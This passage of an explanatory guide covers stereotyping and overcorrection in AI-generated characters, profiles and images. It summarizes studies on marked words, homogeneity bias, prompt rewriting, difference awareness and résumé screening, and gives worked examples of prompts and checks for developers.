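| Mortgage application | White woman, 41 |
| Transfer abroad | White man, 78 |
| Suspected fraud | Asian man, 58 |
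| Closing a late parent's account | White woman, 63 |
| Complaint about a fee | White Hispanic woman, 81 |
| New business account | White man, 27 |

Shuffling the people among the problems matters as much as the counts. If the model matched them itself, it could give the missed loan payment to the only Black customer in every set without changing the totals. A shuffle can also produce that pairing in a single set, but it will not favor that pairing over many sets.

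The bank adds names from a list of common ones and sends the table to the model with this prompt:

> Write a profile of about 80 words for each customer in the table. Keep the name, age, sex, ethnicity and problem exactly as given. Mention ethnicity only if it would come up in the call. Give each customer a different manner and a different level of knowledge about banking, and don't base either on age, sex or ethnicity.

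The last sentence covers traits that the draw left out, but the model may not follow it and might still make the 81-year-old confused and the 23-year-old impatient. If the bank sees this, it can add columns for manner and knowledge of banking to the table and shuffle them too. As with the pictures of chemistry teachers, the bank should check each finished profile against its row.

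## Showing different kinds of people within one group

The bank's ten customers could match their target mix exactly and still be stock characters. A diversity instruction usually names groups, as in "a Black woman" or "a deaf man". The model then includes that person in the story, but it may also make the label the story's topic.

*Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* (2023) reports on 180 short texts that ChatGPT wrote about an Indigenous or a Caucasian person in a field, a store or the subway. ChatGPT stereotyped the Indigenous person in 80% of the field texts, 26% of the store texts and 93% of the subway texts. In one subway text, the Indigenous rider wore "bright ceremonial attire" among "ordinary commuters", while the texts about Caucasian riders simply described them riding the subway.

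### Markedness

Linguists call a group *unmarked* if people treat it as the default and don't name it, and *marked* if people mention it as a difference. Speakers of American English often assume "a lawyer" is a white man, and call other lawyers "a woman lawyer" or "a Black lawyer".

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) made this idea measurable. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. Each model wrote 90 descriptions for each combination, 2,700 in total. The researchers then looked for words significantly more common in one group's descriptions than in those of the unmarked group. For Asian women, a word had to be significantly more common than in descriptions of white people and also than in descriptions of men.

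| Group | Some of the words that set it apart |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, blonde, fair, freckles |
| Black women | strength, resilience, braids, crown |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, almond-shaped |
| Latina women | vibrant, rhythm, curves, curvaceous |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, colorful, intricate |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

The prompts named white people's race too, but the resulting words mostly describe their coloring. The other lists contain a character or a theme.

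None of the distinguishing words was negative, and GPT-4's descriptions had an average sentiment of 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a filter for insults would pass nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering words can still stereotype. "Petite" and "delicate" repeat an old image of Asian women as docile. "Resilient" is a compliment to an individual Black woman, but using it for Black women far more often than for anyone else implies that hardship is normal for them. The researchers cite studies that link the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health.

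Reversing the stereotype has a similar problem, because mentioning a quality only for the group that supposedly lacks it implies that the quality is surprising in that group. GPT-3.5, for example, used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. An instruction to "portray every group positively" could therefore produce more text like this.

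The researchers judged for themselves which of these words count as stereotypes, but a comparison with human writing supports their judgment. For an earlier study, Black and white Americans had described themselves in response to the same prompts. The models' descriptions contained more stereotypes from a published list of stereotypical traits than the human ones did. The list was an imperfect measure, because it couldn't detect words that nobody had thought to include, such as "crown" or "vibrant". GPT-3.5's white characters even scored higher on Black stereotypes than its Black characters did, because the model called so many of the white characters "tall" and "athletic".

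Newer models still show the pattern found in *Marked Personas*. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, compared characters that were identical except for race. GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B all portrayed the Asian characters as more submissive than the white ones. Ministral also portrayed every other racial group as more aggressive than the white characters. Only one of these stereotypes appeared in all three models, so a developer can't assume that the results of testing one model apply to another.

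Markedness, or being seen as a departure from the default, can determine who gets the main role in a picture. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, made 80 pictures from short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets that gave no demographic details. The main figure was a man in 76 pictures, while women appeared in the background of 60. Ferreira also recounts an earlier test in which DALL-E 2 was asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" and drew a woman in a wheelchair watching someone else lead it. The same test found no such problem with "a blonde woman leading a meeting".

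### How much alike the members of a group are

Distinctive words show what a stereotype consists of. To measure how similarly a model depicts a group's members overall, researchers compare whole texts. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the *cosine similarity* of each pair. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. If the average is higher for one group than for another, the model is showing *homogeneity bias*, meaning it depicts the members of that group as more alike.

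Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, used this method on 52,000 texts by GPT-3.5. Each text was about 30 words and described an African, Asian, Hispanic or white American man or woman. They used 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story, and collected 500 texts for each combination of group, gender and format. They compared every pair of texts within each set of 500.

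| Compared with texts about white Americans | Greater similarity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 |
| Asian Americans | 0.31 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 |

A difference of 0.33 standard deviations is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, two random texts about African Americans would be more alike than two random texts about white Americans about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The result held under six other ways of computing similarity. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and most of that difference came from texts about Hispanic women.

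The two most similar stories about African American men both open with "In a world divided by prejudice" and follow a hero who defies stereotypes and inspires others. This suggests that the repetition happens because the model bases the plot on the group label.

In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) repeated the comparison on six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Five of the six depicted Black people as more alike than white people, and five depicted women as more alike than men. In each test, the remaining model did the reverse.

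Lee and Jeon also checked whether the models were simply more certain of the next word when writing about a marked group. If so, raising the temperature might close the gap. But none of the models was more certain when writing about women, and the results for race were small and inconsistent. They conclude that the cause is probably the training data or how models represent groups. That would explain why changing the temperature in an earlier test didn't remove the bias.

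The comparisons above are all between groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 Americans and tested 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, instructing each to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America. They collected 100 answers for each identity from each source.

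The researchers measured variety in four ways, including the share of unusual phrases and the number of different positions on a five-point scale. By nearly every measure, every model's answers were less varied than those of real members of the group. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions. This was true for white people and men too, so a developer who made the texts about Black women as varied as those about white men would still fall short of real variety.

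The models' answers also often resembled what outsiders imagine. Wang and colleagues asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to answer as a member of another group. On a question about what life is like for the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the group members' own in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it tied them to the label by explaining that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, although immigration policy has little to do with eyesight.

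Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, and a phrase like "a blind person" may well come from someone writing about blind people. The explanation also fits white people, who seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' portrayals of a white person were closer to outsiders' portrayals than to white people's own.

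### Saying who someone is

If an explicit label brings up text about a group, a different way of stating identity might bring up something else. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this on five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They stated the identity in one of three ways:

- **A plain label:** "a Hispanic woman".
- **Labeled fields:** a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female".
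- **A name:** "Ms. Garcia".

They combined each of these with three ways of assigning the role: telling the model to be the person, asking it to think of such a person, or presenting an interview in which the person had already answered questions about their identity. The model then wrote a self-description or a social media profile, 100 times for each prompt.

The researchers counted marked words using Cheng and colleagues' method. The table shows the average change in the count from a plain label (for names and fields) or a direct instruction (for interviews).

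| Model | Name | Interview | Labeled fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.9 |

For self-descriptions, the same analysis implies that Gemma starts at about 35 marked words and the larger Llama at 28 when the prompt uses a plain label and a direct instruction. Using a name instead of a label therefore removes about half of these words, and the proportion is similar for the other three models. Names also made the texts within each group more varied. Some models wrote many of the Hispanic characters' self-descriptions in a language other than English when given a plain label, although the prompts were in English, but almost never did so when given a name.

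There is evidence that the interview format reduces stereotyping without making the model overlook the identity. When the models answered opinion surveys, this format brought four of the five significantly closer to the group's real answers. Names made little difference on that test, so they may well weaken the identity signal as well as the stereotype.

Names can also be misread. The researchers chose the surname "Jeanbaptiste" to indicate a Black American, but the models took "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" for a man from Paris. Names can't convey most disabilities either, so the interview is the remaining option for a deaf character, although Lutz and colleagues tested only race and gender. The interview format also led Gemma to drop the role more often and answer as an AI, in some combinations every time.

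### When the rewriting step adds the stereotype

When an image generator rewrites a prompt, it may lose the user's careful wording and can add new stereotypes. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room or a lawyer. They used each prompt without a location and in 31 versions that each named a place and were written in a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

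The rewritten prompts added clichés about each country. The prompt for an "opposition politician in Australia" now included the Sydney Opera House and a koala. A person doing sports in Egypt ran past the pyramids, and a lawyer in Finland stood in a snowy street with a briefcase.

The audit first measured the distance between each place's rewritten prompts and the rewritten prompts for the same subject with no place named. The United States was closest on all three systems, with average distances between 0.21 and 0.31, while Finland reached 0.47. A large distance isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish living room may well differ from an American one.

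A second score detects when the same few details turn up regardless of the subject:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added words are distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain one of the top ten, the score is 0.55, the same as for Swedish-language prompts about Finland on GPT-Image. Swiss scores were above 0.48 on every system. Words such as "alpine", "chalet" and "snow" appeared in prompts about nearly everything, including politics and advertising.

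These scores are for text, and an image model might have drawn the same clichés from the original prompts. Urman and colleagues tested this with two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the pictures had to come from the rewriting. An AI program described the pictures, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

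When the prompts were rewritten, flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2. Kangaroos and the outback distinguished the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones the British ones, only after rewriting. India was a partial exception, because the image models put bindis and dhotis in pictures made from the original prompts too. Rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

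This is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, but the test used only one system's rewrites. For DALL-E 3 and Imagen, the audit shows only that stereotyped prompts and stereotyped pictures occur together, which is weaker evidence. The comparison was also limited to English-speaking settings, apart from a smaller test on Switzerland with results in the same direction. The researchers checked 150 of the AI-written descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details.

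DALL-E 3's rewriting could also increase the range across groups when the prompt named none. Given the prompt "a family", with no place, it described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. When a prompt did name a place, the same step reduced that place to its landmarks. An instruction to the rewriter therefore has to cover both cases, for example by allowing national symbols only when the scene calls for them. Urman and colleagues haven't tested whether this rule would work.

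### Five deaf adults

To vary the members of one group, a developer can keep the identity fixed and change everything else:

1. State the identity once for each person, as a plain fact.
2. Choose age, work, place, temperament and current circumstances outside the model, and shuffle them.
3. Vary the identity itself where it takes different forms. Deaf people may have been deaf from birth or lost their hearing late in life, and they may sign, speak, lip-read or do several of these.
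4. Give each person a situation to deal with, and let the identity drive only some of them. One in five is a reasonable start.
5. Count the words that recur across the profiles, and compare them with profiles written from the same prompt without the label.

Wang and colleagues' results support the second step. They compared demographic labels with other ways of getting as many different answers as possible from each model. On most models, short random biographies with details such as a cat named George and a favorite meal produced the widest range of answers. Every model could reach its widest range without being given a race, gender, age or disability.

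Suppose a publisher needs five profiles for a workbook and asks for "five short profiles of deaf adults". This invented example shows the kind of set that the research would lead one to expect:

| Person | Before |
|---|---|
| Maya, 29, teacher | Lives in a world of silence, but her resilience inspires her students. |
| Daniel, 34, painter | Turns silence into color and inspires other artists. |
| Aisha, 27, dancer | Feels the music through the floor and has overcome every barrier. |
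| Tom, 31, campaigner | Overcame barriers at school and now inspires others through sign language. |
| Grace, 30, baker | Bakes in silence, and her resilience has won over the whole town. |

The five profiles vary in name, job and sex, but each contains at least one of the words "silence", "inspires", "resilience", "overcome" and "barrier". The first two words each appear in three profiles, and the other three each appear in two. All five people are between 27 and 34, and none has a problem unrelated to hearing. A check of only the name, job and sex columns would miss these similarities.

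For the second version, the publisher draws up the facts first and sends them to the model with this prompt:

> Write a two-sentence profile of each person in the table. All five are deaf. Build each profile around the person's situation, and mention deafness only where the table does. Do not use it to explain anyone's temperament, and do not present ordinary activities as achievements.

The result might be:

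| Person | After |
|---|---|
| Walter, 71, retired bus mechanic in Duluth | Stubborn, and in a long dispute with a neighbor over a fence. He lost his hearing at 66 and watches baseball with captions. |
| Priya, 24, lab technician in Houston | Impulsive. She has a cochlear implant, rarely signs, and hasn't told her parents about the motorcycle. |
| Lorraine, 46, tax accountant in Atlanta | Sarcastic and well organized. She runs the bowling league at the deaf club where her parents met, and half the players want her to resign. |
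| Mateo, 38, line cook in Fresno | Shy. The owner has offered him a share of the restaurant, and he signs about it every night with his brother, who thinks it's a trap. |
| Helen, 58, pharmacist in rural Maine | Cheerful and forgetful. She has agreed to host Thanksgiving for both sides of the family at the same hour. |

Only "parents" and "signs" now appear in more than one profile, each in two. Deafness is central to Lorraine's situation, a practical detail for three others, and not mentioned in Helen's profile. If the workbook's readers need to know that Helen is deaf, the heading can include that.

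The prompt doesn't ban "resilience" or "silence" because the model might then repeat other words. When researchers banned models' favorite character names, the models repeated other names instead. Specific facts give the model something else to write about.

A person can do the counting for five profiles. A service that produces hundreds can use Cheng and colleagues' method to find distinctive words, and can also calculate the average similarity between pairs. It should first remove the label, since a word that every profile has to contain makes them all look alike. It needs both measures because very different jobs would lower the similarity score even if every profile ended in resilience, and a word count could miss the same plot told in different words. Someone should also read a sample. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 produced more unusual phrases than people did when its temperature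 was raised to 1.4, but only because it had begun to write nonsense.

### Keeping what a group shares

A developer could get excellent scores by removing every trace of deafness, but the five people described would then seem like hearing people who had been labeled deaf. Many deaf people share a language, and some share schools, clubs and jokes. A reader who grew up in that community might find a description that leaves all of this out as false as the silent world in the first version.

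Removing the markers also wouldn't leave a neutral picture. In the rewriting audit, the prompts for the United States were most similar to the prompts that named no place, so a party in Morocco without anything Moroccan might well look like an American party. Urman and colleagues say that a system should produce different outputs for different cultures.

Their results also show that a culture can be recognizable without being stereotyped. The rewritten prompts for China, Ukraine and Romania had more distinctive vocabulary than the Swiss ones, but it mostly appeared where it was relevant. For example, sarmale (stuffed cabbage rolls) can be part of a Romanian holiday meal, but there is no need to include them in a scene at a Romanian tax office.

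It is harder to say how much shared culture to show, and Urman and colleagues leave that judgment to the people depicted. The studies include little testimony from them. The clearest comes from the nonbinary participants in Wang and colleagues' study. The models' nonbinary characters often said how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, but the participants gave more complicated answers. One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as nonbinary.

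These participants described their own lives and did not judge what a model had written about them. Wang and colleagues warn against letting others make that judgment. In their example, relatives and caretakers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. None of the studies described here asked deaf people about AI-written profiles. The publisher could pay a few deaf readers, some who sign and some who don't, to review the set, since they may disagree about whether the bowling league is a welcome detail or another cliché.

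## How overcorrection shows in text

Overcorrection in text usually shows up only when someone compares outputs, such as many stories from one prompt or the answers to two requests that differ by a word. Unlike a picture of a 1943 German soldier as a Black man, a single story about a female engineer isn't visibly wrong, and neither is a sentence that mentions a character's race.

### More women, same stereotypes

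In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character". They specified only the character's job. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. Each model wrote 7,950 stories, 75 for each of 106 occupations, all in separate conversations. Software inferred the character's gender from the name and was right in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories the researchers labeled by hand.

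In 35 of the 106 occupations, at least 80% of the main characters were women. Men had a similar majority in only five. All ten models showed a smaller share of men than the US workforce has in these jobs, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

The researchers then ranked the jobs by their share of men. They compared each model's ranking with official workforce figures and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. Every model's ranking was closer to the ratings than to the workforce figures. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of jobs in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the workforce figures across the ten models. Ignoring ties, the models put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the ratings did and about 78% in the same order as the workforce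 figures, so the difference is consistent but small. Part of it may arise because the official figures put some jobs, such as writer and author, in one category, which leaves them tied.

Women can be overrepresented while the stereotyped order survives if something pushes every job in the same direction. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of a female character by six, whatever the job:

| Job | Women before | Women after |
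|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 98% |
| Teacher | 70% | 93% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 80% |
| Engineer | 20% | 60% |
| Electrician | 5% | 24% |
| Average | 45% | 71% |

The average share of women has risen well above half, but the jobs rank in the same order by that share, so a reader would still learn that nurses are women and electricians are men. An instruction to "include more women" could have the same effect. Changing the order requires a separate target for each job.

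A user can check for overcorrection by requesting 20 stories about a nurse, 20 about a lawyer and 20 about an electrician, each in a new conversation. If nearly all the lawyers are women and most of the electricians are still men, the model has overcorrected for lawyers and kept the stereotype for electricians.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the increase. Their evidence is that men led 82.0% of the stories written by GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training. But the newer models also differ from GPT-2 XL in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Testing one model before and after its post-training would be more convincing. Repeated names could also contribute. If a model often names its main character Elara, it will produce a woman each time, whether or not anyone trained it to show more women.

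*Generating the Modal Worker*, a larger audit of invented workers, found the same overshoot in some jobs, again without any diversity instruction. In Gemini 2.5's profiles, 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers were women, compared with 15% and 20% in the US workforce. All four models made most chefs women, although women make up 23% of real chefs. Truck drivers and electricians were still mostly men.

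Overcorrection doesn't necessarily increase variety. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. If such a model switches from making every chemist male to making every chemist female, its gender entropy stays at zero.

### Real differences that a model ignores

A model can also overcorrect by treating groups the same when the law or the facts distinguish between them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They built a set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight parts. Four parts concern facts, such as who is overrepresented in a job or what US law allows, and four concern values, such as which of two insults does more harm. In each part, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups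 and half for treating them the same.

In one legal question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. The model has to pick which item the store could refuse to let a job applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. US employers must make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, so the answer is the baseball cap, and a model that treats the two the same gets the law wrong.

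The benchmark has two scores. *Difference awareness* is the model's accuracy on questions where the groups differ. *Contextual awareness* measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, but also picks one out in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 300), or 0.67. Guessing would give about a third on both.

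Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on older fairness tests, scoring 0.95 or higher, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also gave three of the larger models four anti-bias prompts from earlier work. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the value questions but also on factual ones. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither women nor men were. Prompts that encouraged the model to recognize differences made it also draw distinctions where it shouldn't. In a separate trial, when the researchers asked Gemini's chatbot to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch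 first.

A more recent model reacted even more strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the value questions with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. One part asks which group, for example Black or white Americans, needs extra efforts to bring its members into an occupation, or whether neither does. The benchmark's preferred answer is to make such efforts when a minority is underrepresented in a well-paid job. GPT-5.6 gave that answer 76.8% of the time. When the researchers told it, "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and asked again, the figure dropped to 4.8%. Repeating the question without that sentence seems to have lowered it only to 63.1%, though the paper's tables label this test inconsistently.

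People who oppose affirmative action would consider 4.8% an improvement, so the score alone doesn't prove that the model got worse. But for the other half of the questions, the published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.6 correctly chose equal treatment about 44% of the time before the instruction and essentially every time afterwards. The instruction therefore seems to have made the model answer "neither" almost every time, with little regard to the question.

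Zhang and colleagues propose having the model first decide whether group membership matters, then answer. This raised GPT-5.6's score on questions that call for a distinction to 89.7%. But in the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of all questions, when it mattered in only half. It then got only about 14% of the questions that call for equal treatment right, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%.

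Retraining has also had mixed results. *DART* (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 44% to 89% on the value questions and from 40% to 55% on the factual ones. The gain came from questions that don't call for different treatment, as the model's accuracy did not improve on those that do.

Scores on these questions also depend on how a tester formats them. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model explained itself before or after answering. For a typical model and set of questions, format accounted for 90% of the variation in difference awareness, and the rest was random variation between runs. A developer who tests an instruction should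 therefore keep the format fixed.

A developer can run a simple version of the test with two questions, such as the one about the hijab and the baseball cap and the same question with a sun hat in place of the hijab. The developer asks both several times, with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes the model treat the hijab like the sun hat, the instruction needs an exception for law and fact. Wang and colleagues tested instructions to avoid bias, not instructions to show a range of people, but a system prompt can easily contain both.

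Models leave out some real differences even when they aren't instructed to depict a range of people. In the 25 occupations in *Generating the Modal Worker* with usable pay data, the median gap between men's and women's earnings was $7,592 a year. Three of the four models typically gave women and men in the same job identical salaries. That may suit a single invented character, but a class that used the profiles to study pay would find no gap. The models seem to have based salary on occupation alone, so anti-bias training isn't necessarily the cause.

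### Identity mentioned for no reason

A writer can show that a character is Black or Jewish only through words, so some mentions will always be incidental. Overcorrection begins when these mentions accumulate or when the writer identifies only characters from certain groups.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a useful check for identity terms in users' questions. A language model decides whether each term affects the information needed to answer, and the system rewrites the question without any term that doesn't. An editor can check a finished story in a similar way by deleting each mention of identity and seeing what the story loses. A mention that adds nothing isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the only labeled character in a story about a late tax return is "the Korean American accountant", and the clients are white, the wording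 makes the accountant seem like an exception.

*Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models use pronouns, provides the clearest examples. In a text about Elizabeth, who uses "he" and had published a book, the model mentioned three times that Elizabeth was transgender. Another prompt gave a character named Bralyn the pronoun "xe", and the model added a school teaching that there are only two genders. The paper suggests that such pronouns may often appear alongside accounts of mistreatment in the training data.

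These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show that diversity instructions cause it, because the prompts contained none. The same is true of ChatGPT's Indigenous subway rider in ceremonial attire. To establish the cause, researchers would have to run the same requests with and without a diversity instruction and compare the number of mentions. None of the studies described here did this.

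Identity can also shape a story that never mentions it. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) tests for this by replacing "daughter" with "son" in requests for children's stories while keeping the model, narrator and country the same. If the request says nothing about the child's interests, the swap shouldn't systematically limit which activities and roles appear. A parent can try this by requesting ten stories for each word. Multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute. A 2025 study cited in the paper found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and measures of longer texts, including bedtime stories.

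### Neutral wording in place of variety

A model can avoid guessing gender wrongly by not stating it, as in the University of Washington's animal stories, where almost none of the characters were female. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, so the neutral wording did little to represent nonbinary characters either. Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers encourage such wording to counteract bias, but this remains untested.

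A user can check whether neutral wording is hiding a default by repeating the request in 20 new conversations and requiring a name and a pronoun for the character. If 19 of the characters are male, the neutral wording was hiding a male default. Neutral wording is still right when the reader needs only "the applicant" or "the patient".

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. Wang and colleagues point out that a translator can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" and let the user choose.

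### Judging candidates is a different task

Some companies use language models to screen job applicants, and several audits have found that the models' preferences have shifted toward groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models matched résumés and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favored names associated with white people and favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Later models either showed no significant racial gap or favored names associated with Black people by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Models released since 2024 either showed no gender gap or favored women by up to 5.8 points.

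Instructions have not reliably removed such preferences. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the hiring task included realistic details. Every model they tested then favored Black over white candidates and women over men. The gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better, usually reducing the gap to less than one point.

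The preference reversed between older and newer models, but this doesn't show that anti-bias training was the cause, because those models differ in many other ways. The experiment by Karvonen and Marks shows that prompts failed to prevent the bias, but it doesn't show that they caused it. The direction of the bias also varies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of 22 models and 70 professions that found a preference for women almost everywhere, but it also cites a contrary result and suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may matter. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended higher salaries for women than for men, but lower salaries for applicants who weren't white than for those who were.

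Even a small tilt matters here because the candidates are real, and an interview given to one applicant may be taken from another. Applicants also deserve to be judged on their qualifications, and US law generally forbids employers from treating them differently because of race or sex. A company that uses one system prompt for both writing and hiring should therefore state that its diversity instruction applies only to invented people. It can test the screening by sending the same résumé many times, changing only the name.

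### Why the audits disagree

Other audits still find that models underrepresent women or minorities. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) classified 61% of the people in 965 generated pictures as men, including 93% of those in stereotypically male professions. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found almost no gender gap in stories about 25 occupations, but gaps of more than 10% by ethnicity.

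| What the models produced | Who appeared |
|---|---|
| Stories about a named worker (Chen and colleagues) | Women in at least 80% of stories for 35 of 106 jobs |
| Profiles of workers (*Generating the Modal Worker*) | Too many women in some jobs, too few Black workers |
| Sets of stories by occupation (*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*) | Gender gap of about 2%, ethnicity gaps above 10% |
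| Stories about talking animals (Finkley and colleagues) | 2.2% female, 40.6% male |
| Pictures of people at work (*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*) | 61% men |

Genre alone can reverse the direction of a model's gender skew. In one of these audits, GPT-4o wrote about people with jobs, and its share of men was on average 19 percentage points below the workforce figure. Another audit had it write about talking animals, of which 40.2% were male and 2.8% female. Developers have probably worked more on occupations because they are the standard test of gender bias. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have paid them less attention.

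The form of the request also affects how a model assigns gender. A prompt that requires a full name usually forces the model to imply a gender, while an animal can remain "it". A model asked for several characters together can also balance the number of women and men. In the study of 25 occupations, stories by one version of Claude had exactly 12 women and 12 men for 21 of the occupations. If the model had chosen each character's gender separately with even odds, an exact split would have occurred for only about four.

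Testing how a model interprets pronouns can reveal a stereotype even if the model writes mostly about women. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two workers. The four models they tested were three to six times as likely to choose the job that fit the gender stereotype. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the models' choices matched people's perceptions of the jobs more closely than they matched official statistics.

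Models also differ, and they can overrepresent one trait while underrepresenting another. Gemini 2.5's worker profiles were almost as racially varied as the real workforce, unlike those of the other three models, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Averaged over all four models and all occupations, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points too high and the share of Black workers was 9 points too low. An instruction that only asks for "more diversity" could increase both errors, so a developer should measure each trait separately, in the kind of text the product will write, before deciding what to correct.
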